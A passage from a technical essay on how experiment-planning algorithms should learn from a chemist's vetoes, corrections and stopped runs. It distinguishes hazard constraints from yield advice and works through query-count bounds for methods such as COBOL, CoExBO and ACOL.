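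| Ionic liquid | New class of material | Worse than random choice | About the same as the plain planner |

The methods that relied more on the experts performed poorly on the last two tasks. One of them, which lets an expert step in whenever a proposal looks unpromising, triggered more interventions when the expert was wrong, because that was when the expert and the planner disagreed most.

In the polymer task, the experts expected conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to peak at some middle particle size. Instead, conductivity peaked at a middle amount of ceramic and rose steadily as the particles got smaller. The experts were right that clumping would create a peak, but wrong about which setting would show it. Turning their belief into a rule would have produced a prohibition that was well reasoned and confidently stated but false.

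The study is small, with four people and four fitted functions, and a model of someone's first 50 answers cannot update as results come in. But the study is good evidence against treating expert opinions about yield as binding, at least for new materials.

### Why a hazard must not enter as advice

The same features make COBOL unsuitable for a burst-vial veto. Xu and colleagues do not treat the expert's belief as "a constraint that must be satisfied", and they count this as a strength in their comparison of planners because experts can be wrong.

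An experiment can run in COBOL without the chemist's approval in two ways. When a check fails, the planner runs its own candidate, as it did at 140 °C. The planner also stops consulting her when the gap between g_low and g_high is narrow, whether the model is confident that she would approve or that she would refuse. A setting she would almost certainly refuse gets a poor guided score, but the planner still runs it if its predicted yield is high enough for it to be selected anyway.

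A laboratory can't fix this by tuning, because the guarantee is that results will keep up with those of a planner free to try any conditions. If the highest yield lies among the hot, full vials, the only way to meet that guarantee is to run some of them. Regret also measures only yield, so a vial that reaches 90% and survives by luck counts as a success and as evidence that the chemist's advice was poor.

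The variant without checks is closer to a constraint, but it still allows any setting that the expert would reject no more than about half the time. That threshold is reasonable for opinions about yield but far too lenient for hazards.

### Asking which of two experiments is better

Instead of asking for a yes or no, a planner can show the expert two experiments and ask which is better. The standard model for such answers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each experiment a value u, and the probability that someone prefers x to x′ is

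P(x over x′) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(x′)) = S(u(x) − u(x′))

The expert picks the first experiment 73% of the time whether the values are 2 and 1 or −4 and −5, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show that both experiments are forbidden.

A third answer, "neither", fixes this. Treat "run nothing" as an option with a value of 0. Under the usual extension of the model to three options, the probability that she picks it is

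P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^u(x) + e^u(x′))

This is 9% for values of 2 and 1, and 98% for values of −4 and −5, so the two cases are now easy to tell apart. COBOL's reject label fits the same scheme, because it is a comparison between one experiment and "run nothing", with g equal to −u.

Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, use comparisons without that third answer in a planner called CoExBO. Before the campaign, the expert compares random pairs of settings, 100 of them in the tests. A Gaussian process learns from her answers how likely she is to prefer any setting to any other, and the planner averages this over all possible rivals to get one preference score per setting. In each round it then offers two candidates. One comes from the ordinary upper confidence bound. The other comes from a blend of the yield model and her preferences, in which the preferences have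 the weight

σ_f² / (σ_f² + v + γt²σ_f²)

where σ_f² is the variance of the yield model, v is the uncertainty about her preferences, t is the number of the round and γ is 0.01 in the tests. Vague preferences therefore count for little, and all preferences count for less as the campaign goes on. Even if the planner knew her preferences exactly (v = 0), their weight would be 99% in round 1, 50% in round 10 and 10% in round 30. A rule about bursting vials would fade on the same schedule, which is the objection to storing such a rule in πBO's prior.

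The expert sees both candidates, with a breakdown of how much each setting contributed to the predictions. She picks one, and the laboratory runs it. In the vial example, the plain candidate would be 140 °C and the blended one might be 130 °C, so she would have to choose between two dangerous vials.

Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with four battery researchers on the same two carbonate-type mixtures that COBOL later did well on. CoExBO found good mixtures faster than eight other methods, and the researchers chose the better candidate more often when they saw the explanations. Its no-harm guarantee is weaker than COBOL's. The proof shows that the two candidates become equally good in the long run, and it covers only a finite list of settings.

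Xu and colleagues prefer yes-or-no labels to comparisons for reasons unrelated to safety. People's preferences sometimes run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and sometimes a person can't say which of two options is better. COBOL also did better than CoExBO in their battery tests, but the gap may come as much from how each planner adjusts its trust in the expert as from the kind of answer the expert gives.

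### Other planners that consult an expert

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* applies CoExBO's approach to experiments in which lasers compress a fuel pellet. Such a facility typically fires 5 to 10 shots a day on a few experimental days a year, and the planner has five laser settings to adjust. The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network pretrained on related problems, so that it needs fewer shots to adapt. They kept CoExBO's method of combining predictions with the expert's preferences, and the factor γt² that reduces the influence of those preferences over time.

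The expert again chooses one of two candidates. According to the text, the explanations help experts discard candidates that conflict with what they know, but the published algorithm has no step for discarding both. A physicist who refused both would have to do so outside the software, and the planner would learn nothing from the refusal.

Letting an expert's influence fade makes sense for opinions about results. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* cites an earlier study of semiconductor processing in which experts helped most in the early, exploratory phase and the algorithm was more efficient later. The paper's own planner instead protects against bad choices by offering alternatives that all score well and differ clearly from each other, so even someone who knows nothing about the process does about as well as the standard method. That protection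 assumes every alternative is acceptable to run.

*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that lets the expert reject every candidate experiment. It was tested on a simulated two-week culture of hamster cells with eight settings, such as temperature, acidity and the sugar in each feed. The aim was a high concentration of product with a purity above 80%. For each candidate, the planner shows four scores: the predicted concentration, its uncertainty, the probability that the purity is high enough, and how well the result should hold up if the settings drift a little. It offers only candidates that no other candidate beats on every score. The expert sets a minimum for any of the scores and picks a batch from the candidates that meet it. If none do, she can relax a minimum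 or stop the campaign.

In the demonstration, the expert first asked for a 60% probability of sufficient purity, because few candidates had a higher probability after ten initial experiments. Six rounds later, the expert raised the requirement to 90%. Only three candidates then met all the requirements, so the next batch had three experiments instead of five.

Stricker and colleagues also simulated four kinds of user, each over 30 rounds from five random starts. A user who knew the true results and always picked the best candidate did best. One who always picked the worst did poorly, but the planner's model still learned where the good settings were without anyone having run them. The team says the aim was to give people a clear choice, not to beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

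The algorithm learns only from experiments that somebody runs. When the expert removes a candidate for a reason that the four scores don't cover, the algorithm doesn't learn the reason and can propose a similar candidate in the next round. The purity limit is also a different kind of constraint from the vial rule. The planner is given the limit, every run measures the purity, and an impure batch is only a disappointing result, so a 60% chance of meeting the limit is acceptable. Stricker and colleagues separate constrained optimisation, in which the final answer has to meet the limits, from safe optimisation, in which every experiment along the way has to meet them with high probability. Constrained optimisation is enough for purity, but preventing burst vials requires safe optimisation.

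### Where each veto should go

The reason code recorded with a veto is a first indication of whether the veto is a constraint or advice. If doubt remains, asking the expert "Would you still refuse if you knew that the result would be excellent?" usually settles it. The veto is a constraint if the answer is yes, as it would be from a chemist who fears a burst vial. A chemist who expects the product to decompose would say no, because an excellent result would mean that it hadn't, so her veto is advice. For a constraint, the planner also has to determine whether the limit applies to every run or only to the campaign's final recipe.

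| Her answer | Where the veto goes | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and no run may break the limit | Hard rule, or the classifier for hazards with a strict cut-off | Only the expert |
| Yes, but only the final recipe has to meet the limit | Measured constraint with a required probability, like the purity limit | Measurements of that quantity |
| No | Advice, as a label for a planner like COBOL | Results |
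| Not sure, or nobody asked | Hard rule for the time being | Her later answer |

The last row reflects the fact that one mistake is much worse than the other. Treating an opinion about yield as a hard rule may make the campaign miss a good experiment until someone asks the chemist again, but if a hazard is treated as advice, the planner will eventually run the hazardous experiment. A likely reason is therefore not enough to justify treating a veto as advice. In the earlier example, if the chemist had also rejected the vial that was only 40% full, the probability that she was worried about yield would have risen to 80%, but the probability that she was worried about bursting would still have been 19%. That is far too high to ignore, and asking her takes less than a minute. Like any stated reason, her answer still needs to be checked against her later decisions.

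Some vetoes belong in two rows. If the expert refuses a full vial at 130 °C because it may burst and also because she expects a poor yield, the planner should record a constraint on temperature and fill level together, and separate advice about temperature. If the hazard were also recorded as advice, the planner would learn that she dislikes hot vials in general and would avoid hot vials that are half empty, which are safe and may give the best yield.

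Both kinds of veto can then work in the same planner, provided that it applies the hard rules first, removing every forbidden setting before it looks for either the plain candidate or the guided one. In the example with the vial 75% full, the highest plain score among the allowed temperatures is at 110 °C, so a failed check no longer leads to 140 °C. The no-harm guarantee still holds if the rules stay fixed during the campaign, because the theorem applies to any nonempty, closed and bounded set of experiments. Regret is then relative to the best experiment that the chemist would allow.

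## Learning from corrected proposals and stopped runs

A veto gives the planner one forbidden experiment, while a correction also gives it an allowed experiment and the direction from the forbidden one to the allowed one. For example, if the planner proposes heating a vial that is 80% full to 130 °C, the chemist might correct the proposal by lowering the temperature to 105 °C and running it at the same fill level.

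Assume the planner knows her rule has the form "nothing more than b% full above a °C" and at first considers every a from 25 to 150 and every b from 10 to 90 equally likely.

| Her answer | Possible a | Possible b | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25 to 150 | 10 to 90 | 100% |
| Vetoes 130 °C, 80% full | below 130 | below 80 | 73.5% |
| Corrects it to 105 °C, 80% full | 105 to 130 | below 80 | 17.5% |
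| Also offers 130 °C, 60% full | 105 to 130 | 60 to 80 | 5% |

The correction eliminates about three quarters of the rules that the veto left. It excludes any limit on fill alone, such as "nothing more than 70% full", because the two vials were equally full. Her true rule still fits, but so does "nothing above 120 °C". Only a second correction, to the fill level, raises the lower bound on b.

Even if the planner doesn't know the form of the rule, it learns that her answer changes between 105 and 130 °C at this fill level. If heat never makes a vial safer, five yes-or-no questions are enough to find that limit to the nearest degree.

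### Changes made for other reasons

This assumes that the chemist changed only what safety required. Suppose the original proposal was for 18 hours, and she also shortened it to 6 hours because she wanted the result that day. The rule "no run over 12 hours in a vial this full" would also explain the correction. A planner that adopted this rule would forbid long runs at 105 °C, which are safe, and allow a 6-hour run at 130 °C, which may burst the vial.

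She may also move further than necessary. If she picks 90 °C because it is a round number, the planner can still safely conclude that 90 °C is allowed, which puts a between 90 and 130. But if the planner treats 90 °C as the limit, it will wrongly forbid temperatures between 90 and 110 °C. And if she lowered the temperature only to protect the yield, the original proposal was never forbidden.

People's corrections of robots are often imperfect in this way. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The corrections were worse than demonstrations of the task, and the trained robot eventually preferred different actions that scored higher. The researchers therefore use corrections to guide the robot's exploration rather than as the right answer.

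Repeated corrections can help distinguish the rule from convenience. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots, models how a person would correct each proposed action. It gives the robot little freedom where the corrections agree and more where they vary. If the chemist always cools full vials but sometimes shortens the run and other times lengthens it, duration is probably not part of the rule. However, a consistent habit, such as always finishing by 5 p.m., would still look like a rule.

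Asking her is more reliable. The planner can first ask whether she would have allowed the original proposal, then ask about her corrected version with one change undone at a time. If she would accept 18 hours at 105 °C and 80% full, the shorter duration was not a safety requirement.

### Cutting away possible rules

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of a correction, not its size. The robots use model predictive control (MPC), planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. A person who sees the robot about to do something unsafe corrects it by pushing it or pressing a key for a direction such as "left" or "up".

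The safety rule is a weighted sum of r known features of the plan x, with unknown weights θ. A plan is allowed if

g(x, θ) = φ₀(x) + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θᵣφᵣ(x) ≤ 0

The robot chooses the plan that minimises

B(x, θ) = J(x) − γ ln(−g(x, θ))

where J is the cost of the task and γ is a positive number. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of the allowed region, so the robot keeps a margin. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction in direction d, on average, lowers B under the person's true weights, and that the plan was still safe when the person stepped in:

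d · ∇B(x, θ) ≤ 0 and g(x, θ) < 0

Each condition restricts the true weights to one side of a flat boundary, so every correction eliminates some of the possible rules.

Suppose the vials are 80% full and the only unknown is the temperature limit a, which lies between 90 and 150 °C. Suppose also that the yield rises by half a point per degree and γ is 10 points. Minimising B then puts the proposal 20 °C below the assumed limit. The planner starts with the midpoint, 120 °C, and proposes 100 °C. The chemist's limit is 110 °C, and 100 °C is too close to it, so the chemist answers "cooler". The first condition implies that a is at most 120 °C and the second that it is above 100 °C, so this correction narrows the range from 60 degrees to 20.

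The guarantee depends on where the planner places its next guess. Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. The next cut passes through that centre, so it removes at least 1/r of the volume whatever its direction. If the starting region has volume V₀ and contains a ball of acceptable answers with radius ρ, learning succeeds within

K = ln(τᵣρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

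corrections, rounded up, where τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

In the paper's pendulum simulation, with two weights, the formula gives 16. The paper prints 17.28, which does not follow from its stated numbers. Over 50 runs, the method needed 11.8 simulated corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives 69, and the method needed 25 to 30 corrections.

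Fifteen people then tried it, in two computer games and on a real robot arm that poured water into a sink as it moved.

| Task | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Reach through a slot with a simulated arm | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Wrong corrections caused most of the failures, because each correction cuts away candidate rules, and a cut in the wrong place permanently removes the true one. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut slightly or screening out doubtful corrections, but leave both to future work. The method could also succeed without learning the whole rule. In the drone game, every target was higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the top edge, and the learned boundary matched only that edge.

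Most of the evidence on learning from corrections comes from robots and simulations like these, and laboratories differ in ways that affect the mathematics. Someone steering a robot usually steps in before anything has gone wrong, whereas a chemist reviewing a proposal before it runs may find it already well past her limit. If the planner had assumed a limit of 140 °C, it would have proposed 120 °C. Treating her "cooler" as a correction of a safe plan would then keep limits between 120 and 140 °C and discard the true one.

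For a vetoed proposal, the second condition is reversed to g(x, θ) > 0, and the first no longer applies. The corrected version adds the condition that g is at most zero there. The counting argument still holds because the planner's current guess allowed the proposal, so the veto excludes that guess and at least 1/r of the volume with it. K therefore also limits the number of vetoes, provided that every veto is right and the rule has the assumed form.

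A player can correct a drone several times in one flight and see the effect at once, whereas a chemist may review only a few proposals a week. But the chemist can give an exact temperature and explain it, which a person cannot do by pushing a robot arm.

### Runs stopped midway

Sometimes the expert approves an experiment and stops it later. The obvious reading is that something went wrong just before the stop, but it may have been building up for hours. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who keeps a running total of costs that the software cannot see. At step h, the observer stops the run with probability

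S(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b)

where S is the same S-shaped function as in COBOL, c₁ to c_h are the costs so far and b reflects the observer's patience. Costs can be negative, so a good stretch can make up for earlier trouble.

Suppose the chemist checks a pressure gauge every hour, each slightly high reading adds a cost of 1, and b is 5.

| Hour | Total cost | Chance of stopping if still running | Chance that the run ends at this hour |
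|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% | 22% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 6 | 73% | 22% |

The run most often ends at the fifth hour, although the fifth reading is no worse than the first, so a planner that attributed the stop to the last reading alone would learn the wrong rule.

The software estimates the costs by looking for values that make the whole record likely, including every step at which the observer let the run continue. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks as the software visits that situation more often. Estimation is hardest when a stop is almost certain or very unlikely, because one more cost then barely changes the chance of stopping. A chemist who rarely stops a run would therefore reveal little about the small things that worry her.

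The method was tested in a driving game. Five people marked moments of "continual discomfort" in recorded drives, which gave 512 stops. A model trained on those stops then simulated the passenger, so no person stopped a drive during the test. Software that ignored the stops scored 4.9 on average, and software that received a fixed penalty for each stop scored 7.4. Software that learned the hidden costs scored 8.3, or 11.8 when it also subtracted them from its reward at each step.

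If nobody stops a laboratory run, that counts as evidence of the chemist's approval only for the hours when somebody was watching. An overnight run that nobody watched doesn't show whether the chemist would have let it continue.

### What the timing reveals

*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the blame for an intervention over the preceding steps, giving less weight to earlier ones on the grounds that they are less certain causes. If the weight halved for each hour further back, the fifth pressure reading would receive just over half of the blame, which would suit a sudden fault but not a slow build-up.

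Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to intervene after a robot had gone a while without progress, and seldom in response to a single bad step. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not they intervened. A simulated supervisor built on this pattern ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. A chemist might likewise stop a run because nothing has happened for three hours, which reflects a judgement about the result rather than a constraint.

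When a person makes a correction can also help predict what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into holes. At the start of a correction, timing improved the estimate of where the person wanted the shape to go, except when the analysis included the latest corrections. Once the person had let go of the arm, its final position was almost enough to identify the goal, and timing did not improve the estimate.

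A corrected proposal contains the final settings, so how long the chemist hesitated probably adds little information about the limit. A stopped run has no corrected setting, so the time before she stopped it matters more. If she stops a vial at 150 °C after one hour and a similar vial at 130 °C after five hours, the difference suggests how quickly her concern grows with temperature.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses both sources of information. The method turns each of 876 corrections into pairs in which one moment or movement is better than another. Pairs from before the intervention were good for predicting when people would step in, and pairs comparing the corrected movement with the robot's plan were good for identifying the goal. Combining them worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the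 training data.

### Stops, corrections and comparisons

An emergency stop is a narrow kind of evidence. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, make this precise for software that learns a reward w · Φ, where Φ lists the features of a whole run and w holds unknown weights. Every answer from the teacher becomes an inequality:

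w · (Φ(preferred run) − Φ(other run)) ≥ 0

A stop compares a run only with the same run halted early, so it can reveal only the weights of features that occur in that run. A comparison can pair any two runs. Larian and colleagues prove that the set of weights consistent with all possible comparisons is strictly smaller than the corresponding set for stops, for corrections, or for demonstrations.

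The proof assumes unlimited answers, a teacher who never makes a mistake and a reward that is a weighted sum of the listed features. With only five answers of each type, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and stops the most. But stops did better than comparisons in one simulation in which the software chose its questions at random. The main danger was lava, and the stops, which were also simulated, came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched it. Vetoes in a short campaign may have the same advantage, because they concentrate on whatever worries the chemist most.

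The theorem also concerns rewards rather than limits. An expert who stops a run prefers halting it to letting it continue, so a stop includes the option of running nothing further, which a plain comparison of two vials does not.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry little information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adds that many bad strategies never trigger an intervention. For example, in a landing task, software can avoid interventions by landing well or by staying away from the ground. Similarly, a planner that proposed only vials at 30 °C would never receive a veto, but it wouldn't find a good yield.

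### Corrections that no rule explains

Eliminating candidate rules works only if the true rule is among the candidates at the start. Suppose the planner can represent only limits on a weighted sum of temperature and fill level. The chemist accepts a vial at 150 °C, 50% full, and another at 100 °C, 90% full. Any such limit that allows both must also allow a vial halfway between them, at 125 °C and 70% full. But her rule forbids that vial, so she vetoes it, and no limit the planner can represent fits all three answers.

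Xie and colleagues provide a test for a related problem, in which the starting range excludes the true weights. They prove that the remaining region then shrinks towards the edge of the starting range. If the guess is very close to that edge after the last allowed correction, the software reports that its range was probably wrong. In a pendulum simulation with too narrow a range, the software stopped after seven corrections. A missing feature, such as the type of cap on a vial, is harder to handle because there are no true weights to find. A few mistaken corrections could also push the guess to the edge.

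A gentler approach is to measure how well the best available rule explains each correction, and to have the robot learn less from corrections that the rule explains poorly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls this measure situational confidence. A low value suggests that none of the available rules is right, which is different from ordinary uncertainty about which one is.

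For the vials, suppose the planner starts with a 5% probability that its family of rules is wrong. Suppose also that the best rule in the family fails to explain 5% of the expert's corrections if the family is right and 50% if it is wrong. One unexplained correction then raises the probability that the family is wrong to 34%, and a second raises it to 84%.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) found that learning less from corrections that the robot's model explained poorly significantly reduced unintended learning, without harming performance when the corrections were relevant. But the method does not identify the missing feature, and one correction usually provides too little data to find it. A laboratory planner should not just discount a veto it cannot explain, because the reason may be a hazard. It should keep that experiment forbidden, hold back similar ones and ask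 the chemist what it has failed to record.

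## How many vetoes are needed

A chemist who reviews every proposal gives a few dozen answers in a campaign, perhaps a hundred. Whether that is enough depends mainly on whether the planner can choose which vials the chemist judges. If it can, it can find a temperature limit to the nearest degree in seven answers, but if the vials are chosen at random, it needs several hundred for the same precision. The numbers below count acceptances as well as vetoes, because acceptances also carry information.

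### Halving the range

Suppose the planner queries the chemist only about vials 90% full. It is told that she always accepts temperatures below a single limit between 25 and 150 °C and always rejects those above it. The first query tests the midpoint, 87.5 °C. Either answer halves the range, and each later query tests the midpoint of what is left. After k answers, the remaining range is 125/2ᵏ degrees wide, which is 1.95 °C after six answers and 0.98 °C after seven.

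No scheme can guarantee this precision with six yes-or-no answers, because six answers have only 64 possible combinations and there are 125 one-degree intervals to distinguish.

The vial rule also limits the fill level. The planner can find this limit by asking about vials at 150 °C. Seven more answers are enough, because halving a range of 80 percentage points seven times leaves less than one point. The whole rule therefore takes 14 answers, or about a quarter of an hour of her time. Nobody should run most of these vials, so the method works only if she is willing to judge experiments on paper.

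### Labels from random vials

Now suppose the labels come from vials 90% full at random temperatures, spread evenly over the range. A cautious planner takes the highest temperature she has accepted as the limit. Its only errors are then false prohibitions, between that temperature and her real limit. For these errors to cover more than 5% of the range, every random vial must have missed the 5% just below her limit. One vial misses it with probability 0.95, so n vials all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Keeping that below 5% requires

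n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 60

where the formula uses the approximation 0.95 ≈ e^(−0.05). With 60 random labels, the planner can therefore be 95% confident of misjudging at most 5% of vials. Halving gets there in five answers. And 5% of this range is more than 6 °C, so for a precision of 1 °C the number of random labels rises to about 375.

Rules with more edges need more labels. Suppose a process works only inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each of three settings. The planner guesses the smallest box that contains every accepted experiment. Its errors lie in six strips, one along each side. If each strip holds at most a sixth of the permitted error ε, the total is at most ε. The chance that n random labels all miss a given strip of that size is at most e^(−εn/6), and the chance that this happens to any of the six is at most six times as large. Setting that equal to the permitted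 chance of failure, δ, gives

n = (6/ε) ln(6/δ)

With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 120 × ln 120, or about 575 labels. It is cautious because it adds up the worst cases for the six strips. Treating the strips as independent gives about 210 labels, which is still more than most campaigns can supply.

The same argument gives 148 labels for the vial rule, which has two unknown edges. The planner guesses that the forbidden block is the smallest one in the hot, full corner that contains every vetoed vial. The true block covers 12% of the range, so about 18 of the 148 labels would be vetoes. But a 5% error is a poor standard for this rule. Because only 12% of vials are dangerous, a planner that is wrong about 5% of all vials could still allow more than 40% of the dangerous ones. To allow at most 5% of the dangerous vials, the planner would need about 1,230 random labels, including about 148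 vetoes.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the labelled vials come from the same distribution as the vials the planner will later judge, which is false when the planner proposes the vials itself.

### Why chosen questions do better, and when they don't

Most random labels reveal nothing new. After 20 random labels, the stretch that still contains a single limit covers about a tenth of the range on average, so about nine of the next ten random vials fall where the answer is already certain. A chosen question always falls inside the uncertain stretch. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) states that, for a single limit, the number of random labels grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of halving questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Ten times the precision therefore takes ten times as many random labels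 but only three or four more questions.

A planner can often get this benefit by choosing its questions from an existing list. If it has 60 unlabelled vials that differ only in temperature, it can sort them by temperature, ask about the middle one, and repeat with the half that is still uncertain. Six answers are enough to label all 60.

Halving fails when the allowed region is a window in an unknown place. If a crystal forms only within some 5 °C stretch of the range, the planner can't tell from a "no" at 90 °C whether to look higher or lower. It has to try temperatures one by one and may need 24 questions before the first "yes". Wang and Dughmi show that no choice of questions avoids this, because a window can be arbitrarily narrow.

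A single known success removes the problem, because the planner can work outwards from it and find each edge by bisection. For the box over three settings, locating each of the six sides to within 1/120 of the range takes at most seven questions a side, or 42 in all, compared with the bound of 575 for random labels. This is another reason to have the chemist record a few good settings before the campaign. Asking "too hot or too cold?" instead of "yes or no?" would also help.

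Halving can also fail when the planner may ask only about vials from a fixed list and the edge slopes, for example because the chemist allows emptier vials to be hotter. Suppose the listed vials lie along a curve on a plot of temperature against fill level. A straight edge could then separate any one of them from the rest, so the planner can't work out the answer for that vial from the answers for the others. Wang and Dughmi show that the number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does with random labels. If the planner may also invent vials that are not on the list, the number again grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. They note that researchers have often seen invented questions as impractical, because software can produce inputs that make no sense to a person. But an invented vial is only an unusual combination of temperature, fill level and duration, so a chemist can usually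 judge it.

### When the expert makes mistakes

In a plain halving search, one wrong answer sends the planner into the wrong half, and no later answer can correct the mistake. If the chemist is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that all seven answers are right is 21%.

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority. With five independent answers, the majority is wrong when at least three are:

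10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If the expert answers each of the seven questions five times, or 35 times in all, all seven majority decisions are right 66% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 13 answers per question, or 91 in all.

A better scheme keeps a probability for every possible limit and asks about the temperature where "accept" and "reject" are equally likely. A mistaken answer then lowers the probability of the true limit but doesn't eliminate it. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries 0.28 bits of information instead of one, so even the best scheme needs about 25 answers on average to identify the correct degree among 125.

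A constant 20% error rate is probably too pessimistic for most of these questions. A chemist is unlikely to hesitate over a full vial at 40 °C, and her mistakes will tend to fall within a few degrees of her limit. It makes sense to repeat only the last few questions and keep a margin of a few degrees instead of trying to locate the limit exactly.

Repeating a question does not correct a systematic error. If the chemist misremembers the pressure rating of the vials, she will give the same wrong answer five times. Suppose her 20% error rate arises because she holds a mistaken belief on 10% of questions, which she always gets wrong, and slips at random on about 11% of the rest. Taking the majority of five answers then reduces the error only to about 11%, and no number of repetitions gets it below 10%. Even random slips may not be independent if she remembers what she said ten minutes earlier.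 A second chemist or a pressure measurement helps more than a sixth repetition.

### Learning only what the choice requires

A planner looking for the best allowed experiment doesn't need the whole rule. If the highest yield is at 90 °C, it doesn't matter whether the limit is 110 or 112 °C. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) formalize this as constrained linear best-arm identification. An "arm" is one option on a finite list, and each option has a list of d features, x. The reward, θ · x, is known, but the constraint, φ · x ≤ 0, is not. Each query about an option returns φ · x plus random noise, and the aim is to find the allowed option with the highest reward in as few queries as possible.

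They prove a lower bound on the expected number of queries, N. With noise of variance 1 and a permitted chance of error δ, any fixed way of dividing queries among the options needs

N ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max [ xᵀA⁻¹x / (φ · x)² ]

The maximum runs over the options whose reward is at least that of the best allowed option, since the others can't change the choice. The matrix A is the sum of x xᵀ over all options, weighted by each option's share of the queries. The numerator is therefore the remaining uncertainty about an option, which is small if the software has often asked about that option or similar ones. The denominator is the square of the option's distance from the edge of the allowed region.

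The square arises because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Suppose the chemist accepts a borderline vial 60% of the time, and the planner must determine whether her acceptance rate is above 50%. After n independent answers, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so the gap of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors after 100 answers. If she accepts the vial 55% of the time, the gap is half as large and equals two standard errors after 400 answers.

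With the best division of queries, the quantity in brackets is at most d/C², where C is the distance from the edge to the closest option. It reaches this worst case when no option provides information about any other, so each needs its own share of the queries. With three features, a distance of 0.1 and δ at 5%, the full formula then gives about 1,270 queries.

The algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), works in rounds.

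1. Treat every option as uncertain.
2. Divide the round's queries so that the largest remaining uncertainty among the uncertain options is as small as possible.
3. Make the queries, estimate φ by least squares, and compute a lower and an upper bound on the constraint value of each option.
4. Remove the options that are now almost certainly forbidden. Move those that are almost certainly allowed to a separate list.
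5. Remove any option with a lower reward than the best one on that list.
6. Stop when no uncertain options are left, and return the best allowed one. Otherwise start a new round with narrower bounds.

Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL matches the worst-case figure of d/C² apart from logarithmic factors. In one simulation, as they added features unrelated to the edge, methods that spread their queries over all options needed more queries, while ACOL needed about the same number. This is encouraging for a laboratory that records many details of which only two or three matter. In another test, with ten options along a line, a method that asked only about options already known to be allowed needed far more queries than a variant of ACOL that could ask about forbidden ones.

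The total number of queries can still be very large. In a driving simulation, the software used simulated yes-or-no feedback to choose among ready-made controllers for a car. The reward for tasks such as keeping to a target speed was known, but the rules about lanes and distances were not. (The learned constraints also carried over to changed traffic better than penalties did.) ACOL, the most efficient of the methods with a guarantee, needed about 100,000 queries. When the researchers replaced the theoretical width of the bounds with a smaller, hand-tuned one, about 1,000 queries were enough. Above a certain width, the tuned versions always found the right controller in the tests, but they are not guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

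Neither number predicts how many questions a chemist would have to answer. The method treats each answer as a separate random draw, so it needs many answers about options near the edge of what is allowed, whereas a chemist who answers consistently need only be asked once about such a vial. The method also assumes a single linear constraint, which the vial rule isn't, and a known reward, but a laboratory runs a campaign because it doesn't know the yields. The order of questions does carry over to the laboratory. Among vials near the edge, the planner should ask only about those it would run if they were allowed.

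### COBOL's limit on labels

COBOL, the planner that treats the expert's answers as advice, comes with a limit on how often it asks. The result that guarantees no harm also states that, with high probability, the number of labels after T steps is at most of the order of

γ² × log(T × N / δ)

Here γ measures how much can be learned about the expert's belief from T labels, and N is the number of functions needed to approximate, to within 1/T, every belief that COBOL allows. For common kernels, γ and the logarithm of N grow slowly with T, so labels become rarer as the campaign goes on. Xu and colleagues call this the handover guarantee, because the expert eventually hands the job over to the software.

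The limit depends on the kernel that describes the expert's belief. For a linear belief it is of the order of (log T)³. For a smooth nonlinear one over d settings, with the kernel used for the yield model at the start, it is of the order of (log T)^(3(d+1)). In a campaign of 100 steps, with natural logarithms and all constants ignored, these come to

- (4.605)³ ≈ 98 labels in the linear case
- (4.605)¹² ≈ 91 million labels in the smooth case with three settings

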